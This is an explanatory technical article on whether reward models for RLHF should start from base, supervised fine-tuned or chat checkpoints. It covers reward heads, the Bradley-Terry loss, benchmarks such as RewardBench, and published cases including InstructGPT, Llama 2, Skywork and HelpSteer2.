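# Base, supervised fine-tuned or chat checkpoints as starting points for reward models

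## What a reward model is and where its weights come from

A reward model is a language model retrained to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat assistants. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also use the scores to filter training data or pick the best of several answers.

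Developers usually make a reward model by copying an existing language model and training the copy on examples of which answers people preferred, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). The copy starts with the original's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This saved set of weights is called the starting checkpoint. It usually comes from a pretrained base model, a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model or a finished chat model, which differ in how much of the same training sequence they have completed.

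### The training stages and their checkpoints

Each training stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced, as the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used about 15 trillion tokens. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions, because it has only learned to continue text. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then keeps going, including remarks about Jeb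 Bush and John McCain and fragments of a news calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answers in two sentences.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on prompts paired with good example answers, so it learns to answer. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Developers can do this through a reward model or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, in a newer variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from a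 program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical result is right.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the checkpoint from each of these stages in *Tülu 3*, so their 8-billion-parameter model is a convenient example.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (by Meta) | General text | Llama-3.1-8B |
| SFT | Prompts with example answers | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
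| DPO | Preference pairs | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO |
| RLVR | Tasks with checkable answers | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |

Meta released only its base model and a finished chat model with "Instruct" in its name. Google distinguishes the two in Gemma 3 with the suffixes "pt" and "it". Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* that publishers do not regularly release the checkpoints between the base and chat models, and they used Tülu 3 to compare stages. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did the same in *RewardBench 2*. Much of what researchers know about starting checkpoints therefore comes from one family of models. More intermediate checkpoints are now becoming available. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from six stages, and the K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across its six models.

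Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B share a base model but differ in post-training lineage, because different organisations post-trained them on different data. One base model can have many lineages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three for OLMo 3 7B: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

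The labels are also less clear-cut than they look in the table. The developers of Apertus 1.5 put reinforcement learning before DPO, and the K2 Team finished training its largest model with SFT, after reinforcement learning. Many developers now add a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for it often include text in instruction format. The K2 Team's midtraining data even contain records of AI agents at work, written in the team's chat template. A 2026 checkpoint with "base" in its name may well have been trained on a fair number of instructions and answers, so it could differ less from an SFT model than earlier base models did.

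### Turning a checkpoint into a reward model

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revises that list layer by layer. In ordinary use, a final output layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which token comes next. Because a reward model doesn't choose tokens, the developer replaces this output layer with a reward head, a single linear layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce the reward.

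The head normally takes the hidden state at the last token of the answer as its input. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) gives code that does this. The choice makes sense because these models process text from left to right, so only the final position carries information about the whole prompt and answer.

The head is very small. The K2 Team's 7B model has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and about 9 billion weights in all. Converting it to a reward model would replace an output layer of roughly a billion weights with a head of 4,096. The other 8 billion weights would carry over unchanged.

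The head begins with arbitrary weights and its first scores mean nothing. Training on preference pairs fixes that. For each pair, the model scores the prompt with the chosen answer and then the prompt with the rejected one. Call the first score minus the second the margin, *m*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the margin into the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer:

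$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one 2. The margin is 1, *e*⁻¹ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. If the chosen answer scores 4 instead, the margin is 2 and the probability rises to 88%. Equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 103 and 102 also give 73%, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

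The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P$$

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.31 at a margin of 1, and 1.31 at a margin of −1, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss and nudges it in the direction that would widen the margin. The nudges are larger for pairs the model gets wrong than for pairs it already separates well. Training normally changes all the weights in the model, not only those in the head.

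Lambert reports that developers most commonly train a reward model for one pass through the preference data, because further passes risk overfitting, where the model learns quirks of the training pairs and judges new pairs less accurately. Malik and colleagues found this rule too strict, since eight of the eighteen best reward models in their comparison of starting checkpoints and datasets were trained for two passes.

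Some newer reward models have no reward head. Instead, they keep the word-predicting layer and write out a judgment in text. *RRC* (2026) calls these models "generative" and the kind just described "discriminative". The question of which checkpoint to start from is most pressing for discriminative models, because a model that has learned to produce language has to become one that produces a number.

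### Why the starting weights might matter

There is far less preference data than pretraining data. Malik and colleagues trained on two collections, one of 270,000 pairs and one of 80,000. At a generous 2,000 tokens per pair, these total 700 million tokens, about 1/20,000 of the data Meta used to pretrain Llama 3. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) includes results for a Skywork reward model trained on a much larger set of 40 million pairs, but at the same length per pair, even that would be only about 0.5% of Llama 3's pretraining data. Because nearly all the weights are carried over and there is so little data to change them, it would be surprising if the earlier training had no effect on the scores.

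A base model and the SFT model made from it share their pretraining and differ only in post-training, which can be brief. The RLHF Book notes that a few thousand SFT examples can change a model substantially, so a few hundred thousand preference pairs might be enough to erase the difference. But post-training has grown, and the K2 Team's largest model went through 330 billion tokens of SFT, several hundred times the 700 million tokens estimated above for training a reward model. The amount of training therefore doesn't settle whether one starting checkpoint is better than another. The useful evidence comes from experiments that train reward models on the same pairs from several checkpoints and compare the results.

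### How researchers compare reward models

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of test questions on which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Measuring this requires knowing which answer is better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues point out that accuracy on older collections of human preferences reaches at most 60% to 70%, because the people who labelled the answers disagreed. For their benchmark, RewardBench, they chose pairs of answers where one is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug in one of two programs.

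RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets clearly better answers to open-ended requests against worse ones.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and rejected answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model scores refusals higher for dangerous requests, and also whether it scores real answers higher when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word.
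- Reasoning (1,431) consists of 984 programming pairs and 447 mathematical ones, with weights that make the two subjects count equally.

Random guessing would score 50%. The original overall score also included a fifth section, made of older preference test sets, at half weight. Ahrabian and colleagues average only the four sections above, so their totals are not directly comparable with those in the original RewardBench paper.

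Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475 prompts), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), focus (495), which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and ties (102), where several answers are equally correct. About 70% of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. RewardBench had reused prompts from existing tests, so models may already have been trained on them.

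Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right one highest, so random guessing would get 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, and some of that drop probably comes from the format. A model that wins 90% of single comparisons would win three in a row only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so each prompt counts for more in a smaller domain. Ten more correct answers raise the total by one point in precise instruction following but by only a third of a point in focus. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model at 84.1% and two generative reward models at about 70%.

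Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin. A correct ranking counts the same whether the margin is 0.01 or 5, although the first implies about a 50% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better and the second about 99%. Calibration is how closely these implied probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, the higher-scoring answer is better in about 73% of the pairs where the margin is about 1.

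Researchers also test reward models by using them and examining the results. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and only the order of the scores matters. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, does change those weights. It trains the language model, called the policy, to earn higher rewards, and does so in small steps so that no single batch of scores can change the policy too much. The size of the differences between scores can then matter as well as their order, and the policy may drift toward answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

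A base model's weights are shaped mainly by general text, so a reward model built from one has to learn what a good answer is from the preference pairs. An SFT model, the usual starting point since OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, has already adapted to prompts and answers but has not yet been through preference training. A chat model has been through full post-training, often at another company, so the reward model starts with whatever preferences that training instilled.

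## Starting from the supervised fine-tuned model

Starting reward models from an SFT model goes back to an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They used the resulting supervised summarizer to write the first summaries for people to compare, and they initialized both the reward model and the policy with its weights.

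People preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to those the Reddit authors wrote 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Other groups adopted the method with few changes, including its choice of starting checkpoint.

### The new head

Only the reward head's weights are new. Stiennon and colleagues drew each one at random from a normal distribution whose spread depends on *d*, the number of entries in the hidden state:

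$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{1}{d+1}\right)$$

The second term is the variance, so in the 6.7B model, where *d* is 4,096, a typical head weight is about 1/√4,097, or 0.016. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the 4,096 products. If the entries have a typical size of about 1, each product adds about 1/4,097 to the variance of the score, for a total of about 1. Most of the initial scores then fall between −2 and 2, however wide the model is.

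That is a convenient place to start. If the weights were ten times larger, the first margins would be around 10 in either direction. The model would begin almost certain of the wrong answer on about half the pairs, and training would first have to undo these accidental preferences. If all the weights were zero, the first update would change only the head, because the training signal reaches the rest of the model through the head's weights.

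Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the pipeline with the open Pythia models and checked the original paper against OpenAI's code. They give the second term as 1/√(*d* + 1) and call the 2020 formula a typo. The two versions agree if the older one gives a variance and the newer one a standard deviation. Code that used 1/(*d* + 1) as the standard deviation would produce first scores of about 0.016, and nearly every pair would start at close to even odds.

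A reward model's quality depends partly on the random seed. Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's starting weights and the order of the data both affected the results, so they trained with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. The effect was small in Huang and colleagues' reproduction. Across four seeds, validation accuracy averaged 62.8% for the 1B model, 66.9% for the 2.8B model and 68.9% for the 6.9B model, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. A half-point gap between two starting checkpoints could therefore easily be due to chance.

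The average score varied far more. For the 2.8B model, it had a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds, because the training loss depends only on differences between scores and doesn't constrain their average. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this after training by shifting all the scores so that the Reddit authors' summaries averaged 0. OpenAI's 2019 code, documented in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), also rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, both before and after training. This gives PPO rewards on a consistent scale, regardless of the head's random initialization.

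### The case for the SFT model

Stiennon and colleagues started their reward model from the SFT model without giving a reason. One clear advantage is that the SFT model had already been trained on the input format. The summarizer received every post in the same template, with the forum name, title and text in a fixed order and "TL;DR:" at the end. The SFT model had learned from more than 100,000 examples that a summary comes next. The pretrained model had not, so the researchers filled the space before each post with other posts and good summaries to get it to produce one.

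Without such help, Huang and colleagues' base model responds to one post by copying its title and then repeating itself, while their SFT model writes a one-sentence summary. A reward model that starts from the SFT checkpoint doesn't have to learn what a summary is from preference pairs, so more of the preference data can teach it to tell good summaries from bad ones.

The same argument applies to chat assistants, whose templates contain special markers for the start and end of each turn. The reward head often reads the hidden state at the final marker. SFT trains a model on these markers, and a base model may lack that training.

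There is also a match between the reward model and the answers it has to score. PPO starts from the SFT model, so the policy's first answers are the SFT model's own. Stiennon and colleagues then kept the policy nearby by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{policy}}}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and the fraction compares the probabilities that the current policy and the original SFT model give to the answer. The penalty grows when the policy favours answers that the SFT model would rarely write. One stated purpose of the penalty was to avoid answers too different from those the reward model had seen in training. Starting the reward model from the SFT weights also helps because its internal representations already suit this kind of text.

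Both arguments are plausible, but neither Stiennon and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues trained a reward model from the pretrained checkpoint to test them.

A more practical advantage of starting from the SFT model is that the reward model is compatible with the other models used in PPO. PPO needs a value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished one will earn. PPO uses these predictions to estimate which tokens helped. Stiennon and colleagues started the value model from the reward model's weights. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treats this as the standard method and reports that such a value model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate. If the reward model starts from the SFT model, the policy, reward model and value model all come from one checkpoint and divide text into the same tokens. Mixing models that divide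 text differently is awkward enough that Malik and colleagues left such combinations out of their PPO experiments.

### What InstructGPT actually started from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the recipe from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Researchers often cite the resulting model, InstructGPT, as the example of starting from SFT, and the paper's main text describes building the reward model from the SFT model.

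Their Appendix C gives a different account of the final reward model. This 6-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards for policies of all three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. It started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, which included school science questions, reading-comprehension tests and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That GPT-3 model had therefore been through supervised training, but not on the contractors' demonstrations of good answers used to train InstructGPT's SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose it "mostly" for "historical reasons" and found "similar results when initializing the RM from the GPT-3 or SFT models".

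That remark is the main source for the view that the starting checkpoint hardly matters. It makes the right comparison, between a base model and an SFT model, and the amounts of data make it believable. The SFT models trained on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for 16 epochs, or roughly 208,000 examples. The reward model's data had 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked answers each, so a single pass covered 132,000 to 297,000 answers. A base model would have seen about as many prompts and answers during reward-model training as the SFT model saw during SFT, which gave it a good chance to catch up.

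Ouyang and colleagues give little evidence for the remark, though. They published no table or graph of the comparison, and they don't specify whether the results were similar in accuracy, training loss or the quality of the policies, or how large a difference would still have counted as similar. They had one preference dataset, and the remark concerns a reward model of one size.

Noisy labels would also have made a real difference harder to detect. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about the rate expected if each labeler independently picked the worse answer one time in six. With that error rate, a reward model that became 3 percentage points better at identifying the better answer would gain only 2 points when measured against the labels. In a separate experiment, reward models matched the choices of the labelers who provided their training data 72.4% of the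 time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, a difference of nearly 3 points.

The paper gives the starting checkpoint only one sentence, perhaps because other decisions caused the team more obvious trouble. The reward model quickly overfitted if they trained it for more than one pass. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for the value model.

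The remark is also about models from 2022. InstructGPT's SFT stage was far smaller than the K2 Team's, so its base and SFT checkpoints were probably much more alike than current ones are. Later measurements contradict the claim of "similar results". Malik and colleagues found that every post-trained Llama checkpoint they tried gave a more accurate reward model than the base model did, and Ahrabian and colleagues report gains of up to 14% from replacing the most common starting model.

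### Why it remained the default

When the Allen Institute's researchers compared PPO with DPO in *Tülu 3* (2024), they followed the OpenAI recipe closely, including the random initialization of the reward head in the 1/√(*d* + 1) form. They trained this reward model only once and didn't try to improve it, partly because better results on reward-model benchmarks don't necessarily lead to better policies. PPO also needed much more compute. A run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO scored slightly below DPO on average, and the team chose DPO for preference training.

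To build the final 8B assistant, the team trained a reward model from the Tülu 3 SFT model on the same 271,409 preference pairs they had used for DPO. Training the reward model took 9 hours on eight GPUs. The team used its weights to initialize the value model for the last stage, RLVR. The rewards in that stage came only from programs that checked the model's responses, because adding the reward model's scores had made the results noisier.

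The researchers tested this use of the weights in an earlier experiment on school mathematics problems. They started the value model from either a reward model or a DPO checkpoint, and the reward model gave better results both on the mathematics and on average across their other tests. They report no such comparison for the reward model's own starting checkpoint. They could have started it from a DPO checkpoint, which was available by then, instead of the earlier SFT one. They don't explain why they didn't, but one possible reason is that the DPO checkpoint had already been trained on the same preference pairs.

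Some researchers use SFT to teach preferences as well as the answer format. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024), the SFT stage trains a base model on answers that annotators had marked as better in preference datasets. The first reward model starts from that SFT model and trains on human labels for only 15% of the data. Its own scores then help to label more data. With so few human labels, starting from an SFT model could help more than it did for InstructGPT. But because this SFT model has also learned to write the preferred answers, an improvement over the base model would not show whether the format or the preferences had helped.

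Malik and colleagues also call SFT the standard starting point, and they ran most of their initial search for good training settings on reward models started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. They cite InstructGPT as a precedent, although its final reward model started elsewhere. But they say this only of a developer's *first* reward model. In the classic sequence, developers need a reward model before they can begin reinforcement learning, so the SFT model is the most advanced checkpoint they have at that point. After a round of reinforcement learning they have a better one, which Malik and colleagues note could be the starting point for a retrained reward model. Meta started the reward models for Llama 2 from chat checkpoints in 2023, and now that companies publish finished chat models, developers can start even their first reward model from one.

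## Starting from a finished chat model

Developers start reward models from chat models for two reasons. Meta wanted the reward model to have the same knowledge as the policy it would score. Most builders of open reward models have taken the strongest chat model they could get, whatever the policy. These aims can conflict. For a 7B policy built on Mistral, Meta's reasoning implies using a reward model also built on Mistral, while the open builders would probably use a larger model from another company.

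### Llama 2 and shared knowledge

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models for Meta's assistant Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They started both from "pretrained chat model checkpoints" so that "the reward model 'knows' what the chat model knows". They argue that a mismatch in information could otherwise lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, meaning invented facts that the chat model presents as true.

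They don't explain how this would happen, but it is easy to imagine. Suppose the policy writes a biography with a made-up birthplace. A reward model with no information about the person can't detect the error, and it may score the biography above one that leaves the birthplace out, because specific answers usually look better. Training would then teach the policy to invent more details. A reward model with much more information than the policy could also cause trouble. It would reward correct details that the policy could only guess, which encourages guessing if a correct guess raises the reward more than a wrong one lowers it.

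This is a good argument for building the reward model and policy on the same base model, but a weaker one for using the chat version. Touvron and colleagues attribute the shared knowledge to pretraining, and the Llama 2 base model had already been through all 2 trillion tokens of it. The SFT stage used only 27,540 examples, so it can't have added many facts. Shared pretraining can also leave both models with the same factual errors, which the reward model won't detect when the policy repeats them.

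It isn't entirely clear which checkpoint Meta used. "Pretrained chat model" could refer to the SFT model, a later version of Llama 2-Chat or even the base model. Touvron and colleagues call the policy "the pretrained language model" when they describe PPO, although it had already been through SFT, so they may use "pretrained" to mean "already trained". Their training settings for the reward models give a learning rate for "the 70B parameter Llama 2-Chat", which suggests that they started from some chat model.

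Meta updated its reward models as Llama 2-Chat improved. It trained five successive versions of the assistant with RLHF and collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. The 14 batches contained 1.4 million comparisons in total, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those in its training data. Each new version of the assistant wrote somewhat different answers, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before the next round of tuning. It then used the best reward model available to select answers through best-of-N sampling, and fine-tuned the next version on them. In the later rounds it added PPO.

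Touvron and colleagues describe this renewal in terms of data and don't say whether each new reward model also started from the newest chat checkpoint. If Meta kept using an early checkpoint, the reward model would still have shared the policy's pretraining but missed the later rounds of post-training.

Meta's reward-model experiments compare loss functions, model sizes and amounts of data, but not starting checkpoints. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the finished helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 53.8% for a reward model from the Open Assistant project, built on the much smaller DeBERTa V3 Large. Neither outside model had trained on Meta's comparisons, so these gaps don't show whether starting from a chat model helped. The experiments also didn't test whether a reward model with a different start would have given higher scores to invented facts.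 Meta's reason is therefore a plausible conjecture, although Malik and colleagues later used PPO to test the broader idea of shared lineage.

### Taking the strongest chat model

Within months of Llama 2's release, other developers were building reward models on its chat version. Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe one in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. They started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained it on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. Nectar has 183,000 prompts, which yield 3.8 million pairs of answers, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*.

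Zhu and colleagues don't say why they started from a chat model, but their reason can't have been Meta's. Their policy came from Openchat 3.5, which is based on Mistral-7B, so it and the reward model had different pretraining. For the next version, *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues started from Yi-34B-Chat. Nexusflow used it to train another 7B policy from the Mistral-based Openchat line, so the reward model and policy now differed in size as well as pretraining. The reward model's average accuracy on tests of human preference, truthfulness and safety rose from 73.8% to 76.7%. The new model was nearly five times larger and came from a different chat model, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

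There is a good case for starting from a company's chat model even when the policy is unrelated to it, because the chat model has already learned from preference data that an outside developer may not be able to buy or even see. Llama 2-Chat, for example, was trained using reward models that had learned from Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, so anyone who downloaded it got some benefit from that data. The developer also gets whatever else the model learned in post-training, including preferences that nobody would have chosen for a reward model.

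In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started from two "existing aligned models", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it. They gave each a randomly initialized reward head and trained both models for two passes over about 80,000 preference pairs. In October 2024, the 27B model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard with a score of 93.8%, and the 8B model ranked seventh with 92.5%.

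Liu and colleagues varied the training data and the loss function but not the starting checkpoint. Better data made a big difference. The same chat checkpoints scored only 86.9% and 88.1%, more than 5 points lower, when trained on an existing collection of 700,000 pairs. The loss function mattered much less. Of the eight they tried on the 27B model, seven gave scores between 92.3% and 93.8%, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss highest. They never trained a reward model from either base model, so the high scores show that starting from a chat model can work very well but not that it was necessary.

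Starting from a chat model may have given an unfair advantage on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers found that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork data might overlap with test prompts. These came from a set written by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and the maintainers suspected that Meta had trained that model on the test prompts. If so, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may have seen them too, which would help any reward model built on it. The scores rose slightly, to 93.1% and 94.3%, after the overlapping pairs were removed from the Skywork data, but this can't rule out an advantage from the chat model's earlier training.

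Model names make the starting checkpoint hard to trace. The 8B model is called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, without the "Instruct" of the checkpoint it came from. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a second series, trained on 26 million pairs, with names such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B. In the Qwen3 family, a plain name normally means the chat model, because the base models have "Base" in their names. Meta instead gives its base models the plain name and adds "Instruct" for the chat models, so the Llama names alone don't show which kind of checkpoint was used.

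The second series again shows how much data can do. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2% of the 27B model from 2024. The 1.7B model averaged 75.2%, higher than the 73.8% of INF-ORM, a 70B reward model. *Amulet* (2025) reports that INF-ORM started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and led RewardBench in May 2025. Having much more and better preference data evidently helped the 1.7B model more than starting from a strong 70B chat model helped INF-ORM.

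### HelpSteer2-Preference and a second starting point

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave better reward models in early experiments than the Llama-3.1-70B base model. It was also a better starting point than Llama-3-70B and Nemotron 4 340B, which is almost five times its size. The paper gives no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the advantage is unknown, but the claim contradicts InstructGPT's report of "similar results".

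Wang and colleagues then added an intermediate step, using an existing Nvidia dataset in which annotators rated single answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained the chat model to predict these ratings by minimizing the squared error, which gave a regression reward model that scored 93.0% on RewardBench. They used its weights, including the head, as the starting checkpoint for a second reward model, which they trained on 6,766 preference pairs.

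For each pair, annotators had also marked the strength of the preference, *s*, as 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues tried three losses. The regular one was the Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores *s*. The "margin" loss, which Meta had introduced for Llama 2, subtracts *s* from the difference in scores before calculating the probability, so the model has to separate the answers more widely when the preference is strong. The third, their own "scaled" loss, multiplies the ordinary loss by *s*:

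$$\text{loss} = -s \log P$$

A pair with a strong preference thus counts three times as much as one with a slight preference. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

| Loss | From Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | From the regression reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Starting from the regression model raised the score by 1.0 to 1.5 points with every loss. But the regression model had already scored 93.0%, and only the scaled loss improved on that. The researchers then extrapolated from the regression model through the final one, moving the weights further in the same direction. With an extrapolation factor of 1.52, the score reached 94.1%, the highest on RewardBench on 1 October 2024.

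Wang and colleagues suggest that the regression model is a good starting point for Bradley-Terry training because it already gives sensible scores, while a model with a new head begins with a high loss. When they instead trained the Bradley-Terry model first and used it to initialize the regression model, the result scored 92.2%, worse than regression alone. The Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, so regression training began with very large errors on ratings between 0 and 4.

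The new preference data also mattered, because it added judgments that the old helpfulness ratings didn't contain. When the researchers converted those ratings into pairs and used them for the second stage instead, the model scored 92.9%, no better than the regression model it had started from.

Some of these differences are small enough to doubt. For each setting, the researchers tested several saved checkpoints and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. They also searched about 30 extrapolation factors. Choosing the best of many results tends to raise the reported score, so a gain of 0.4 points from extrapolation could be partly luck.

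Nvidia's setup also fits Meta's argument, because the policy and the reward model both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Training the policy with the new reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0. But that checkpoint was one of the strongest chat models available, so we can't tell from this result whether sharing a checkpoint or starting from a strong one helped.

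Reward models have since become common starting points themselves. In their 2025 paper, the Skywork researchers found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either started, directly or indirectly, from the same model, for which they cite their 2024 work, or were trained on very similar data. The number of leaderboard models that started from a chat model is therefore weaker evidence for that choice than it looks, because many of them are variations on one recipe rather than the result of independent decisions that a chat model was best.

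### Reward models that write critiques

Generative reward models need a chat model for a more practical reason. They have to read a request to judge one or more answers, write an assessment and finish with a score or verdict that a program can extract. A chat model can do this before any reward-model training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% on RewardBench when researchers simply asked it to judge the answers.

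Wang and colleagues trained the same chat model on their annotators' written reasons for preferring one answer. It then scored 88.1%, only 4 points higher than before this training and well below the 92.7% they got with a reward head and the scaled loss. When trained to name the better answer without giving reasons, the model scored 90.0%. They had few training examples, and later projects have relied more on reinforcement learning.

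The starting checkpoint is especially important when a reward model is trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques, and training makes the ones that reach the right verdict more likely. If a base model continues the user's text and never reaches a verdict, all its attempts earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. Developers can avoid this by starting with a model that already follows instructions, or by adding a short supervised stage, often called a cold start, to teach the task.

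In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM as a cold start before reinforcement learning. The model writes its own principles for judging a request, then a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. To build the training data, they sampled several critiques for each set of answers. They discarded critiques that ranked the answers wrongly, as well as sets that the model judged correctly on every attempt, because those were too easy. For cases the model struggled with, they also tried telling it which answer was best. They then trained the model on the remaining critiques and on general instruction data. During reinforcement learning, a correct judgment earned +1 and an incorrect one −1. The model had to know the right format already, because there was no separate reward for using it.

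They call the starting checkpoint Gemma-2-27B, which is ambiguous. Google uses that name for the base model, but the Skywork researchers used it in a table as shorthand for the chat version. The general instruction data in the cold start would make sense for a base model, but it could equally well have kept a chat model from forgetting how to follow other instructions.

*RM-R1* (2025) offers a clearer comparison, although both of its starting points were already post-trained. It trains reward models that write out criteria and reason about the answers before choosing one. Some versions start from Qwen's Instruct models, and others from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a reasoning model's output. The paper tests them on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model can recognize better content when the answers vary in style.

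| Size and start | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 66.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 70.2% |
| 7B reasoning | 64.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% | 85.3% | 72.4% |
| 14B Instruct | 75.6% | 75.4% | 60.6% | 93.6% | 76.1% |
| 14B reasoning | 71.8% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 94.1% | 81.5% |
| 32B Instruct | 75.3% | 80.2% | 66.8% | 93.9% | 79.1% |
| 32B reasoning | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 83.9% |

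Starting from the reasoning model gave better average results at every size, mostly because it led by 12 to 17 points in mathematics. It was slightly worse on chat each time. The overall winner also depends on the benchmark. In results compiled by the Skywork researchers, the 32B Instruct version scores higher on RewardBench (92.9% to 90.9%) and on RMB, another preference benchmark (73.0% to 69.8%). A developer who wants to score mathematical answers would probably choose the reasoning model, but there is no similar reason to choose it for ordinary conversation.

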